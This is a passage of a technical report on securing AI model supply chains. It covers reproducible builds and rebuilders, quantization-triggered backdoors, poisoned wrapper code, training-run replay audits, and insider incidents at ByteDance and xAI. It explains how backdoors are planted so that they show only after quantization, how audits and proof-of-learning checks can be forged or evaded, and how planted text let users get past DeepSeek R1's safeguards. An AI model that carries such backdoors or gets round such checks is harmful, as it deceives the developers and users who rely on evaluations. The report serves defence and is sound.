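According to *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026), by May 2026 the newer service had reproduced 97.2% of forky's packages for PC processors and 95.6% of those in the current stable release, trixie. It had reproduced only 82.7% of trixie's security updates. Just 15 source packages accounted for the shortfall, so the percentage could change quickly. But people install security updates in a hurry, which makes them a good place to hide malicious code.

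Debian began to enforce reproducibility on 9 May 2026. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's software would keep a new package out of the testing version if nobody could reproduce it, and would block an update that made a reproducible package unreproducible. Older packages that fail can stay for now, and Gevers added in a follow-up message that developers can request exceptions. Levsen calls reaching 100% reproducibility "a political decision and nothing technical".

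A package that is reproducible today may not be in a few years. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarizes a study of F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, in which researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had already reproduced once. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those builds matched, so about 78% of the total were still reproducible. Most of the failed builds needed a library that was no longer available. An AI company that wants to be able to repeat a model conversion in three years should therefore store the tools along with the weights.

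### Google's OSS Rebuild

Debian can set rules for its own packages, but npm and PyPI distribute whatever their users upload. *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) describes a Google service that rebuilds packages from these registries and from the Rust language's registry without the maintainers' help. The service works out how a package was probably built, repeats the build, and publishes a SLSA provenance record if the result matches the published package. It doesn't issue a record if the published package contains code that isn't in the public repository. Version 0.1.1 of flatmap-stream should have failed this check, though OSS Rebuild covers only the most popular packages in each registry and might not have included it.

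*No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) tested OSS Rebuild and a similar tool, Oracle's Macaron, on 10,449 popular pure-Python releases from PyPI. OSS Rebuild produced a package for 56.5% of them and Macaron for 68.0%. Macaron's most common failure was not finding the source repository. Only 19.1% of the packages OSS Rebuild produced and 15.4% of Macaron's were identical to the published ones.

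Most of the mismatches seem to be harmless. OSS Rebuild removes known variations, such as differences in compression, before comparing two packages. Dietrich and White wrote a tool that does this more thoroughly, and it classified 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's packages as equivalent to the published ones when both came from the same source. Removing these variations makes rebuilding much more useful, but an attacker can hide changes in any part of a file that the comparison ignores. The rules should therefore ignore only content that can't affect what the program does.

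Neither tool handles packages with compiled parts, which made up 1,731 of the 12,180 releases in the original sample. Software for running models on graphics chips often has compiled parts, so the service is least helpful for some of the packages that AI companies depend on most.

### What a match proves and who should rebuild

A match shows that the published file came from the stated source and tools, but the source could still be harmful, as Tan's XZ archive was, or the tools could be, as Thompson's compiler was. Debaudit, a newer Debian service, covers the step before the build by checking that Debian's source packages match what the original developers published, according to a Reproducible Builds report reposted on longform.social.

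A match also proves little if one person controls both builds. Levsen, who helps run reproduce.debian.net, asked his audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him, and invited them to set up their own rebuilders. Debian had five or six rebuilders at the time. The tool debian-repro-status checks a computer's packages against several rebuilders but doesn't display how many parties have confirmed each package. Its developer explained in Reproducible Builds' *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released* that a user could list three servers, two of which belonged to the same operator.

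Rebuilders are independent only if no single break-in or instruction can affect all of them. They need different administrators and credentials, and preferably different hosting companies. The developers of DevGuard, a security product, build it on GitHub's machines and again on a GitLab service hosted by the German government, then compare the hashes. They argue that this protects against build tampering better than provenance alone (Reproducible Builds, 2026). The TanStack attack supports their argument, since its malicious packages had valid provenance.

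Users can also require confirmation before installing any package. A demonstration called repro-threshold makes a Debian system check each package with two rebuilders and block any that they haven't confirmed. If a computer requires confirmation from at least m of n rebuilders, an attacker must corrupt m of them to get an altered package installed, or n − m + 1 to block a genuine one. With five rebuilders and a threshold of three, either attack requires corrupting three. With a threshold of five, an attacker would have to corrupt all five to get an altered package installed, but one broken rebuilder could stop every update.

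Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest trusting the hash that more than half of the builders report. This is sensible for a distribution with thousands of packages. An AI company releases far fewer files, so it could require every rebuild to match and hold a release until someone has explained any difference.

### From a reviewed checkpoint to a shipped file

Before shipping a checkpoint, a company may merge in an adapter produced by further training (*fine-tuning*), convert the checkpoint to another file format, or quantize the weights. A conversion might go from safetensors, a common format for sharing weights, to GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. All three steps are calculations on existing numbers, so a second party can repeat them with much less computation than a training run requires.

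For example, a quantizer might convert a block of three weights, 0.70, −0.31 and 0.12, to a format that stores whole numbers from −7 to 7. It sets the scale to 0.1 so that the largest weight becomes 7, then divides each weight by the scale and rounds, which gives 7, −3 and 1. When the model runs, the software multiplies these numbers by the scale and gets 0.70, −0.30 and 0.10. Anyone with the checkpoint and the same version of the tool can repeat this for every block and compare the hash of the finished file with the published hash.

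Repeating the conversion with a clean copy of the quantizer would expose a tampered one. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites an attack in which a compromised tool rounds some weights in the wrong direction. If the tool had converted 0.12 to 2, the clean copy would have produced 1, and the hashes of the two converted models would differ.

To make the result repeatable, the company has to record and fix:

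- the hashes of the checkpoint and any adapters, and the strength and order in which it merged them;
- the versions of the converter and quantizer, and the settings used to compile them;
- the precision of each part of the model, since a "4-bit" file often stores some layers at higher precision;
- the calibration data, which some methods run through the model to decide how to round;
- the type of processor, any default settings that affect its arithmetic, and any random seed;
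- the descriptive information, or metadata, that the converter writes into the file.

The rounding depends on whether the company merges the adapter before it quantizes the model. Suppose a weight is 0.64 and the adapter adds 0.02. If the company merges first, it quantizes 0.66 and gets 7. If it quantizes first, it gets 6, and the software adds the adapter's 0.02 to 0.60 when the model runs.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) tested how well outsiders can reproduce published model conversions. For one model with 1.5 billion weights, converting the developer's checkpoint to 16-bit GGUF produced a file identical to the published one, even on a different machine. The result is encouraging but covers only one repository. A newer version of the converter produced the same weights with different metadata, so the hash of the whole file would have changed.

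The quantized files were harder to reproduce because all the model cards (the descriptions published with the models) left out two settings that would take only a line or two to publish. One is the precision chosen for each part of the model, which a rebuilder can read from the file. The other is whether the compiler fused multiplications and additions into single operations, which changes the rounding slightly. GGUF has no field for this second setting. The calibration data can also vary with the machine that produces it.

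An insider could also misuse these settings. A rebuilder who takes each layer's precision from the published file will confirm whatever choice the engineer made, including one designed to weaken a safeguard, so someone has to approve the settings along with the source.

Comparing the models' answers is a poor replacement for comparing hashes, because untampered conversions also change some answers, and a few malicious changes would be easy to miss among them. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) put one image classifier through several standard converters. The original model labelled one photograph a golden retriever, with a probability of 0.14 against 0.12 for cocker spaniel, and a converted version labelled it a cocker spaniel. Another conversion corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and introduced 114 new ones, so its accuracy hardly changed. The results also depended on which 256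 images the converter had used for calibration.

Anyone can repeat the conversion of openly published weights. If a company keeps its weights secret, an outside rebuilder needs a copy, which creates another opportunity for theft. The company could instead let an outside inspector run the conversion on a separate machine on its premises. Having a second internal team repeat the conversion with its own credentials would be easier to arrange and would still catch a substitution by a single engineer.

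### Weights that turn harmful when rounded

With the scale fixed at 0.1, every weight from 0.65 up to 0.75 becomes 7, so many different checkpoints give the same quantized file. For example, 0.70, −0.27 and 0.06 also become 7, −3 and 1.

An attacker can exploit this in three steps. They first train a model to misbehave. Then they work out, for each weight, the range of values that quantization would round to the same number. Finally, they train the model to behave well again while keeping every weight within its range. The full-precision model now passes its tests, but quantizing it brings back the harmful version.

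Kazuki Egashira and others first did this to language models in 2024. They attacked simple quantization methods, for which an attacker can calculate the ranges exactly. If the largest weight in a block sets the scale, as 0.70 does in the example, the attacker has to keep that weight fixed but can change the others within their ranges.

The most popular GGUF formats, called k-quants, are more complicated. They try several scales for each block and choose one that keeps the overall rounding error small, so changing one weight can affect how the others round. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that approximate ranges are good enough. They let each weight move only between its original value and its rounded value, so a weight of 0.12 that rounds to 0.10 could move anywhere between the two. They also froze the weights that matter most for the scales, which left about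 75% to 82% of the weights free to change.

They attacked Llama 3.1 8B and two smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The table gives the results for Llama and a common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M:

| Test | Original model | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code samples with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
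| Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original, so an evaluator choosing between the two might well have preferred it. Its scores on general knowledge hardly changed. In another experiment, a 3-billion-weight Llama model gave harmful answers to attackers' prompts in none of the tests at full precision and in 75% of them at 4-bit precision.

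The attacker doesn't need to know which GGUF format the victim will choose. Egashira and colleagues also prepared Llama for nine formats at once. Depending on the format, 11% to 44% of the code it wrote was then free of detected flaws, and 24% to 86% of its answers mentioned McDonald's. The attack carried over less well to other quantization methods. With one called GPTQ, the share of safe code from a small Qwen model fell from 96.0% to 42.6%, but the model almost never mentioned McDonald's.

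An independent rebuild doesn't protect against a backdoor that quantization triggers, because everyone who repeats the conversion with a clean quantizer gets the same harmful file. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two models that quantize to the same file can behave differently at full precision. They conclude that any certification must include the model in the form people will use.

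Reviewing the base model isn't enough if the company merges in an adapter. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, the attacker supplies only an adapter, leaves the base model and the quantizer untouched, and doesn't know the quantization settings. An engineer on a fine-tuning team could do the same without access to the main checkpoint. The company should require approval for every adapter and test the merged model after quantizing it.

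### Testing and repairing the quantized model

Evaluating the quantized file would have easily exposed the attacks on Llama. The 4-bit model mentioned McDonald's in most of its answers, and testers would not have needed a secret phrase to see this. A company has to run the same tests on each format it ships, which is substantial work for a developer who publishes nine formats but little for a company that serves only one or two.

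Tests can still miss the behaviour if they leave out something that the deployed model will have. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes a quantization backdoor in a model that uses software tools. In ten runs of each prompt, the 4-bit version called the attacker's tool every time and the 16-bit version never did. The attacker had also trained in a trigger phrase, but the 4-bit version called the tool without it. But the benchmark's test cases left the attacker's tool off the lists they gave the model. A company that used those cases would have underestimated the risk, because a real system usually offers the model its whole catalogue of tools.

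An attacker might in future get a trigger phrase to work properly, so that the quantized model misbehaves only when the phrase appears in its input. Testing the quantized file would then be no more reliable than testing for any other backdoor, though still better than testing a different file.

Egashira and colleagues added a little random noise to the weights before quantizing. The noise moves some weights across a rounding boundary, which disrupts the harmful pattern. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 restored the 3-billion-weight Qwen model's original code security without much loss of quality. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 noticeably reduced quality. Nobody yet has a rule for choosing the amount of noise in advance.

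The noise need not prevent an independent rebuild, because the company can generate it from a recorded seed. The company should pick the seed only after freezing the checkpoint, because an insider who knew the exact noise beforehand could probably adjust the weights to compensate for it.

*ReQOR* (2026) proposes repairing the quantized model, using the full-precision one as a reference for how it should behave. The defender needs a small set of harmless examples and doesn't need to know whether an attack has taken place. The method assumes the model behaves well at full precision. That assumption fits a backdoor that only quantization activates, but the repair would leave any other backdoor in place. Repair also produces a new file, which needs its own tests and hash.

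A rebuild adds evidence about where the quantized file came from, even when evaluators have tested that file. This is useful because researchers may have examined the full-precision checkpoint in ways they can't easily repeat on every quantized version.

### Prompt templates and wrapper code

A model also depends on files that contain no weights. A prompt template puts the user's message into the form the model expects and may add instructions. Wrapper code sends the prompt to the model and can edit the answer before the user sees it. Configuration files set options for both.

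Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, changed the answers of fifteen models by altering only the wrapper and a configuration file. The wrapper contained a hidden marker. The configuration file contained a hash of the wrapper and a second hash that only someone with a secret key could compute from the marker. At run time the wrapper recomputed both hashes and, if both matched the stored values, changed the finished answer. A person or scanner examining either file alone would not have found a readable trigger.

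The check worked correctly in every run and added less than 0.5% to the response time. In the main tests on five models, the change, a harmless one such as an added banner, was still visible in 91% to 100% of answers. Reordering recommendations worked only 17% of the time, mostly because few answers contained a list to reorder.

Scanners and other defences reduced the attack's success rate to between 68% and 82%, but these figures are hard to interpret. For a small Llama model, signing the weights without the wrapper apparently reduced the rate from 98% to 75%, even though a signature can't affect a file it doesn't cover. Arif and colleagues attribute such variations to how the answers were displayed, parsed and filtered. They say more plainly that signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and the configuration, blocks the attack, which is convincing as long as the signer approved the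 clean version.

The attack is harder for outsiders because the secret key isn't in the published files, so somebody has to supply it on the computer where the wrapper runs. An engineer who manages a company's servers can do that, but a stranger who uploads a poisoned bundle to Hugging Face usually can't. The engineer's colleagues can read the wrapper code, though, because it is ordinary text. Even a reviewer who can't guess the key can see that the code computes hashes and then edits the model's answer, and can ask why.

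A check that covers only the weights would miss such changes even when everything is in one file. GGUF files often include the prompt template in their metadata, next to harmless details such as the model's name. Because converter versions write different metadata, a rebuilder might compare only the weights and miss a changed template. The rebuilder should compare the template exactly and ignore only the fields that the software never uses.

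## Training runs: what can be repeated, recorded and checked

Repeating a conversion can show that a quantized file came from a particular checkpoint, but not how that checkpoint was produced. Like a software build, training turns data, code and settings into a file. If a second team could repeat the run and get the same hash, an engineer could no longer tamper with it unnoticed. But reruns normally give different weights, and a large run costs too much to repeat in full. Researchers have made real progress on making reruns match, but the cost remains, so most proposals check only part of a run.

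### Why reruns differ

Computers round most of the numbers they use in training. In 32-bit arithmetic, the representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the computer subtracts first and adds the 1 afterwards, it gets 1.

A training run involves many long sums, and graphics chips (GPUs) split each one into parts that they add in parallel. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why the order of addition varies. It depends on how many chips share the work and, for some operations, on which part of a chip finishes first. The software may also time several versions of a routine and pick the fastest, which can change from run to run. A different order can change the last digit of a sum, and that difference can grow because each training step starts from the weights that the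 previous step produced.

Fixing the random seed and switching on the software's deterministic mode is often enough to repeat a run on the same machines, but not on different ones. Using the same seed and software, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got identical results from repeated runs on one type of GPU, but different trained models when they changed the GPU type (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*).

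*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further causes of differences between training runs. Some machines round once when they calculate a×b+c, and others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat values extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed gives different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. The order of the training data can also change when a company adds machines.

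### Repeatable training and its cost

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed these differences. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position, and it defines the training data as a single sequence that doesn't depend on the number of machines. Where chips handle tiny values differently, it makes all of them behave like the least capable one.

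Rhyner and colleagues used this software to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, and released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a training step on a single ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. The researchers report that the method takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as training in BF16, a common 16-bit number format.

CertiSum, the paper's own method, is faster because it avoids most of the rounding instead of fixing the order. It works with 4-bit numbers, whose products are so short that a 32-bit sum can often hold the exact answer, and exact answers don't depend on order. The software checks with little computation whether a sum was certain to be exact and recalculates it if not. In one test, 99.2% of the results would have been exact in any order. An 8-billion-parameter model stayed identical on AMD and NVIDIA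 chips through 200 training steps. That is a short test, but the method's guarantee shouldn't weaken in a longer run. With larger inputs, the method made each step take 11.8% to 60.5% longer.

A company that repeats a run on its own identical machines needs less than this. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic mode can cut throughput by up to 37.9% in the backward pass through the model's attention layers, a part of training that helps calculate how the weights should change, and offers schedules that recover some of the loss. The slowdown across a whole training run can be much smaller. Rhyner and colleagues list a reported overhead of 2% for the training library Megatron Core, which repeats a run only if the configuration stays the same. *DASH* also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in the industry. Developers want it for finding bugs, so some of them may already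 have what a security check would need.

A finished model's answers can also differ between types and numbers of GPUs, even when the model always picks the most likely next word, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes routines that gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs, with a performance overhead of about 61.5%. Later work reduced the overhead to about 34%.

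An inspector who held the approved weights could eventually check a hosted model by rerunning a recorded request and comparing the numbers the model computed for each word with those from the company's server. If everything else matched, a difference would mean the server had used other weights. For this to work, the company would have to record the prompt, the settings and the random draws, and the numbers reported by the server would have to be genuine.

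### Replaying part of a run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to check a training run without repeating all of it. The trainer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records which data it used in between, with a signature for the data. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the one the trainer saved. Hardware differences make an exact match unlikely, so the verifier accepts any result within a chosen distance of the saved checkpoint.

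To save work, the verifier reruns only the segments (the stretches between saved checkpoints) in which the weights changed most, because Jia and colleagues expected a forger to produce unusually large changes in the weights. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.

Both shortcuts can be exploited. In one published attack, the forger invents a series of checkpoints so close together that every jump falls within the tolerance. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that shorter segments defeat that attack, but then devised others that needed less computation and worked under many settings. They also showed that a forger can steer the verifier towards segments the forger has chosen. In their view, nobody can prove this kind of check secure without a better understanding of how training works.

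Proof-of-learning was also designed to counter a different opponent. It was meant for settling disputes over who had trained a model and for checking work done by untrusted contractors, so it targets cheats who want to use less computation than honest training requires. An engineer who plants a backdoor isn't trying to save computation, and may run the whole training and a little more.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) examines how to check whether a model came from the data its developer declared, in the harder case where the opponent can use any feasible amount of resources. The developer must calculate the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single bit of the data then gives a completely different order, so the developer can't choose a convenient order and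 find data to fit it.

Their second tool uses the fact that a model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and less well later. The verifier takes 1% of the documents from each segment and checks whether the effect appears at the right checkpoint. Running these tests on every segment takes about 1.3% of the computing used for training. On GPT-2, a small language model, the tests detected a record that combined two different runs, and another with invented checkpoints in the middle.

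However, the verifier can test only the documents it knows about. A large undeclared addition causes a jump in the weights, so the verifier can see which segment to rerun. In one experiment, adding 5% undeclared computer code to one segment was enough to make it look suspicious. A modest addition to a few segments would go unnoticed, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect an inserted backdoor. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces that data during training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed verifying training data as an unsolved problem.

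The tolerance is especially dangerous with backdoors, since a very small change to the weights may be enough to insert one. Srivastava and colleagues eliminated it by having the trainer and the auditor both calculate in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer, which usually erases the differences between their chips' results. Occasionally a value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near such midpoints, and the auditor uses the recorded direction where the two disagree.

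With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for an image model with 23 million parameters and for further training of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. A trainer who lied about the rounding could choose only among models that honest training on the agreed data might have produced. Srivastava and colleagues think this rules out planting a particular backdoor, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

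Exact results also make disputes easy to settle. If both sides hold hashes of 1,000 checkpoints, they can compare the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. They can find the segment where the runs diverged in about ten comparisons, and a judge has to rerun only that segment. However, the auditor must first repeat the whole run.

A cryptographic proof that the training was correct would need no trusted auditor, but these proofs are still very slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes for one training step on 16 images, compared with 6 seconds for their own method. Secure hardware that signs a statement about what it ran is much faster, but Srivastava and colleagues warn that its guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

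### The odds of catching one altered segment

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments, and an auditor reruns 50 of them, chosen at random, and checks that the results match the originals exactly. If an engineer altered one segment, the auditor has a 5% chance of picking it. If the engineer altered ten, the chance of picking at least one is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and if a hundred, more than 99%. To have a 95% chance of catching the engineer, the auditor must rerun about 260 segments if ten were altered, and 950 if only one was.

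Partial replay is therefore good at exposing a trainer who skipped much of the work, but poor at catching a backdoor planted in one place. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their own system in *SciCheck*. Rerunning 29 segments catches at least 95% of runs in which a tenth of the work is invented. They reran ten, so if a single segment had been altered, the chance of rerunning it would have been 1.5% to 12%. The reruns took less than a second and a half, but the models had at most 500,000 parameters. The complete check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining, mainly because the verifier also trained a reference model.

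Nguyen and colleagues found several ways to weaken such a check by accident:

- The trainer must hand over hashes of all the checkpoints before anyone chooses the segments. If the choices come out one stage at a time, a trainer who has seen the last one can safely fake the rest.
- Each segment has to start from exactly the weights with which the previous one ended, and the last has to end with the released model. Otherwise a trainer could submit honest segments from one run and release the model from another.
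- A loose tolerance lets partly faked work through. In one test, a segment passed although the trainer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

Inside a company, the people who run the training shouldn't choose the segments either. Selecting them with a random number from outside the company, published after the company has handed over the hashes, would prevent anyone from controlling the choice.

An auditor can also do better than choosing segments at random. An altered training script usually takes effect when a job restarts, so the auditor could rerun the segment after every restart. Other obvious candidates are segments in which someone edited stored data or the weights changed unusually. A 5% chance of discovery may be enough to deter an employee who would lose their career, though probably not an intelligence service.

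Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to each check a few steps of Open-1B until they have covered the whole run, rather than just a sample of it. This suits a model whose weights and data are public. A company that keeps both secret would have to do all the checking itself or let in an inspector, and the checking would still take at least as much work as one extra training run.

### A short final stage

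Many models go through a short round of fine-tuning before release, and a company can repeat that round in full. If the main run used 10,000 chips for 90 days and the fine-tuning used 100 chips for three, repeating the fine-tuning would add about one three-thousandth to the computing bill. A second team with its own credentials could start from the recorded checkpoint, run the approved script on the approved data, and require the resulting weights to have the same hash as the originals. If someone had changed even one document during the original fine-tuning, the hashes would almost certainly differ.

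Rerunning fine-tuning on a second set of machines and comparing the results seems one of the most useful checks available, and companies with identical machines in two places need only deterministic mode to do it. An insider who wants a backdoor to last has good reason to add it at a late stage like this, because less training follows that might weaken it. However, the rerun can't show that the starting checkpoint is clean. A backdoor from the main training run would be present at the start of both copies, and fine-tuning might leave it in place.

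Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat. The model generates answers, a program or another model grades them, and the grades determine how the weights change. An exact rerun has to reproduce the answers and grades as well as the arithmetic. According to Rhyner and colleagues, the software that generates the answers and the software that updates the weights often use different routines and split the work differently, so they produce slightly different results from the same model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to make those results identical bit for bit.

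A cheaper option is to save the answers and grades and repeat only the updates. The second team would then rely on saved files that somebody could have altered, so it should regenerate a random sample of them. Some companies now spend so much on reinforcement learning that even this stage may be too expensive to repeat.

### Signed records of training

A provenance record for training would list what went into a run and tie the list to the hash of the finished weights. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that the record should contain the datasets and how the trainer sampled them, the version of the training code, the software libraries, the settings and random seeds, the type of chip, and the start and finish times. The trainer signs the record, and an automatic gate checks it before anyone may train the model further or release it. The gate can admit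 a model, block it, or set it aside for a person to examine.

This is still only a proposal. Tan and colleagues describe how they would test the gate, including on models with backdoors, but report no measurements. Their list also leaves out the hashes of intermediate checkpoints and the exact order of the data, both of which an auditor would need to replay a segment. Recording them would take little storage, since a hash is only a few bytes, but the company would also have to keep the checkpoints themselves.

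Some of the tools needed for these checks already exist. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes and signs models and datasets on the GPU. Gan and Ghodsi say that hashing the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT2-XL on a CPU can take 26 seconds, which discourages people from checking a model every time they load it. *Sentry* was up to 269 times faster than their CPU baseline for models and up to 180 times faster for datasets. It can hash each layer separately, so a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning changed only the intended layers. It can also hash a dataset in a way that doesn't depend on the order of the data, which helps because training programs shuffle it.

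*Sentry* also narrows a gap in the check described for swapped training files, which a program can defeat by hashing the approved file and then giving the model a different one. Gan and Ghodsi's software hashes the data once it is in the GPU's memory, so an attacker has fewer chances to swap it afterwards. But they assume that whoever runs the check is honest, and an administrator may not be.

A signed training record is only as trustworthy as the system that signed it, and the checkpoint's hash can't confirm that the record is true. Cesarano and Monperrus attribute this to the lack of bit-for-bit reproducibility in trained weights. Open-1B is an exception, but it is a small model whose developers planned for reproducibility from the start. For most models, a false record with a genuine signature would be hard to disprove. Replay and records work best together, because the record commits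 the trainer to a specific claim and each replayed segment tests part of it.

### Poisoned data and undetectable backdoors

A perfect record, confirmed by a full rerun, would show which data a developer used, but not whether that data was harmless. In a *data poisoning* attack, someone adds documents that teach the model a hidden rule, or backdoor. Each document might contain an unusual phrase followed by the behaviour the attacker wants, and the model learns to connect the two. If the documents were in the dataset when the company approved it, every faithful rerun will produce the same backdoor.

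The 250 documents that sufficed to plant a simple backdoor in Anthropic's experiment would be nearly impossible to find by reading samples. If a dataset contained a billion documents and reviewers read 10,000 of them at random, they would have about one chance in 400 of seeing even one of the 250. A more complicated hidden aim might need more data. An automatic search for strange repeated phrases would be better than human readers at finding a crude attack, but less useful against harmful data that looks ordinary, such as the lists of numbers that passed on a teacher model's traits.

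Testing the finished model may not help either. In *Planting undetectable backdoors in machine learning models* (2022), which Srivastava and colleagues cite, Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that a dishonest trainer can give a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. The trigger works like a digital signature, so only someone with the trainer's secret key can make an input that activates the backdoor. The proof assumes that nobody can forge such signatures, which most of modern cryptography also assumes, and that the tester can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. A tester who could examine the weights might notice the part that checks the signature.

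They also described a backdoor that stays hidden from someone who has both the weights and the training data. Their proof covers only certain simple models built on randomly chosen features, not today's large language models, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve. In this attack, the trainer uses the agreed data and follows the agreed procedure, but tampers with the supposedly random numbers. An auditor who accepted those numbers from the trainer and reran the training would get a perfect match. Choi and colleagues' rule that the seed must come from the dataset's hash should block this attack, since the trainer could no longer pick the numbers freely.

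The best protection against ordinary poisoning is probably to control who can add data and to record every addition. Two-person review is more useful for a file of 500 new documents, which a colleague can read, than for a 40-gigabyte replacement. If someone later discovers a backdoor, a record of which data each segment used lets investigators find the documents and the account that added them. The company can then resume training from the last checkpoint saved before the run reached any of those documents, which may save most of the cost of starting again.

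## Unauthorized changes inside AI companies

Rules about who may change training data or a model's settings work only if employees can't get around them. Two AI companies have publicly confirmed unauthorized changes by insiders. An intern at ByteDance disrupted the training of a model, and someone at xAI rewrote the instructions of a chatbot already in public use.

### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern on its advertising technology team in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the company confirmed the dismissal only in October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media.

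Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* summarizes rumours that went much further than the company's own account. According to these rumours, the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, used malware connected with Hugging Face to add broken code, and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called that figure exaggerated without giving its own, and said the incident had not affected the project or its business.

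In November ByteDance sued the former intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company accused the intern of tampering with code in June and July because of dissatisfaction with resources, the same motive given in earlier rumours. ByteDance still maintained that the tampering had affected only a research initiative and no official projects. The method is known only in general terms, as altered code that interfered with training, and most of the detail comes from one side of the lawsuit.

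Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack sabotage because it makes a model worse, and they expect ordinary performance monitoring to catch it fairly easily. The dates suggest that detection can still take weeks. Training jobs also fail for innocent reasons, so colleagues would probably suspect a bug first. An insider who wanted the run to succeed and the model to behave slightly differently would not have left even failed jobs as evidence.

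### Grok's system prompt

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers users of the social network X. Like most chatbots, Grok has a *system prompt*, a set of instructions the company gives the model with each conversation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt. Grok then began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. By the next day, Grok appeared normal again.

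xAI said that an unauthorized change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompts. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and to add checks to stop employees from changing them without review. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* notes that the company did not disclose who had made the change or how.

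The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February. Even if the company tightened its procedure after that, one person could apparently still get around it in May.

The Decoder confirms that the prompts did appear on GitHub. It is much harder for an outsider to tell whether xAI added the extra checks it promised, or whether the published prompts match the live ones. Someone who edits the live prompt without permission has no reason to edit the public copy, and users can't see which text the servers send to the model. Some users asked Grok, which replied that its instructions told it to accept the "white genocide" story as real, but chatbots often invent such answers. Publication would be a better safeguard if the servers rejected any prompt whose hash didn't match the public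 version.

Neither company reported altered weights in a released model. The closest case that Banerjee and Aarne describe involved an outsider, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. In 2025 Pliny put malicious text in public code repositories, which the Chinese company DeepSeek then used to train its model R1. Users could then exploit the planted text to bypass the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote, so it warrants some caution. If the account is right, DeepSeek's own training process put the change into the weights, and nobody had to break into the company.

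### Hidden loyalties

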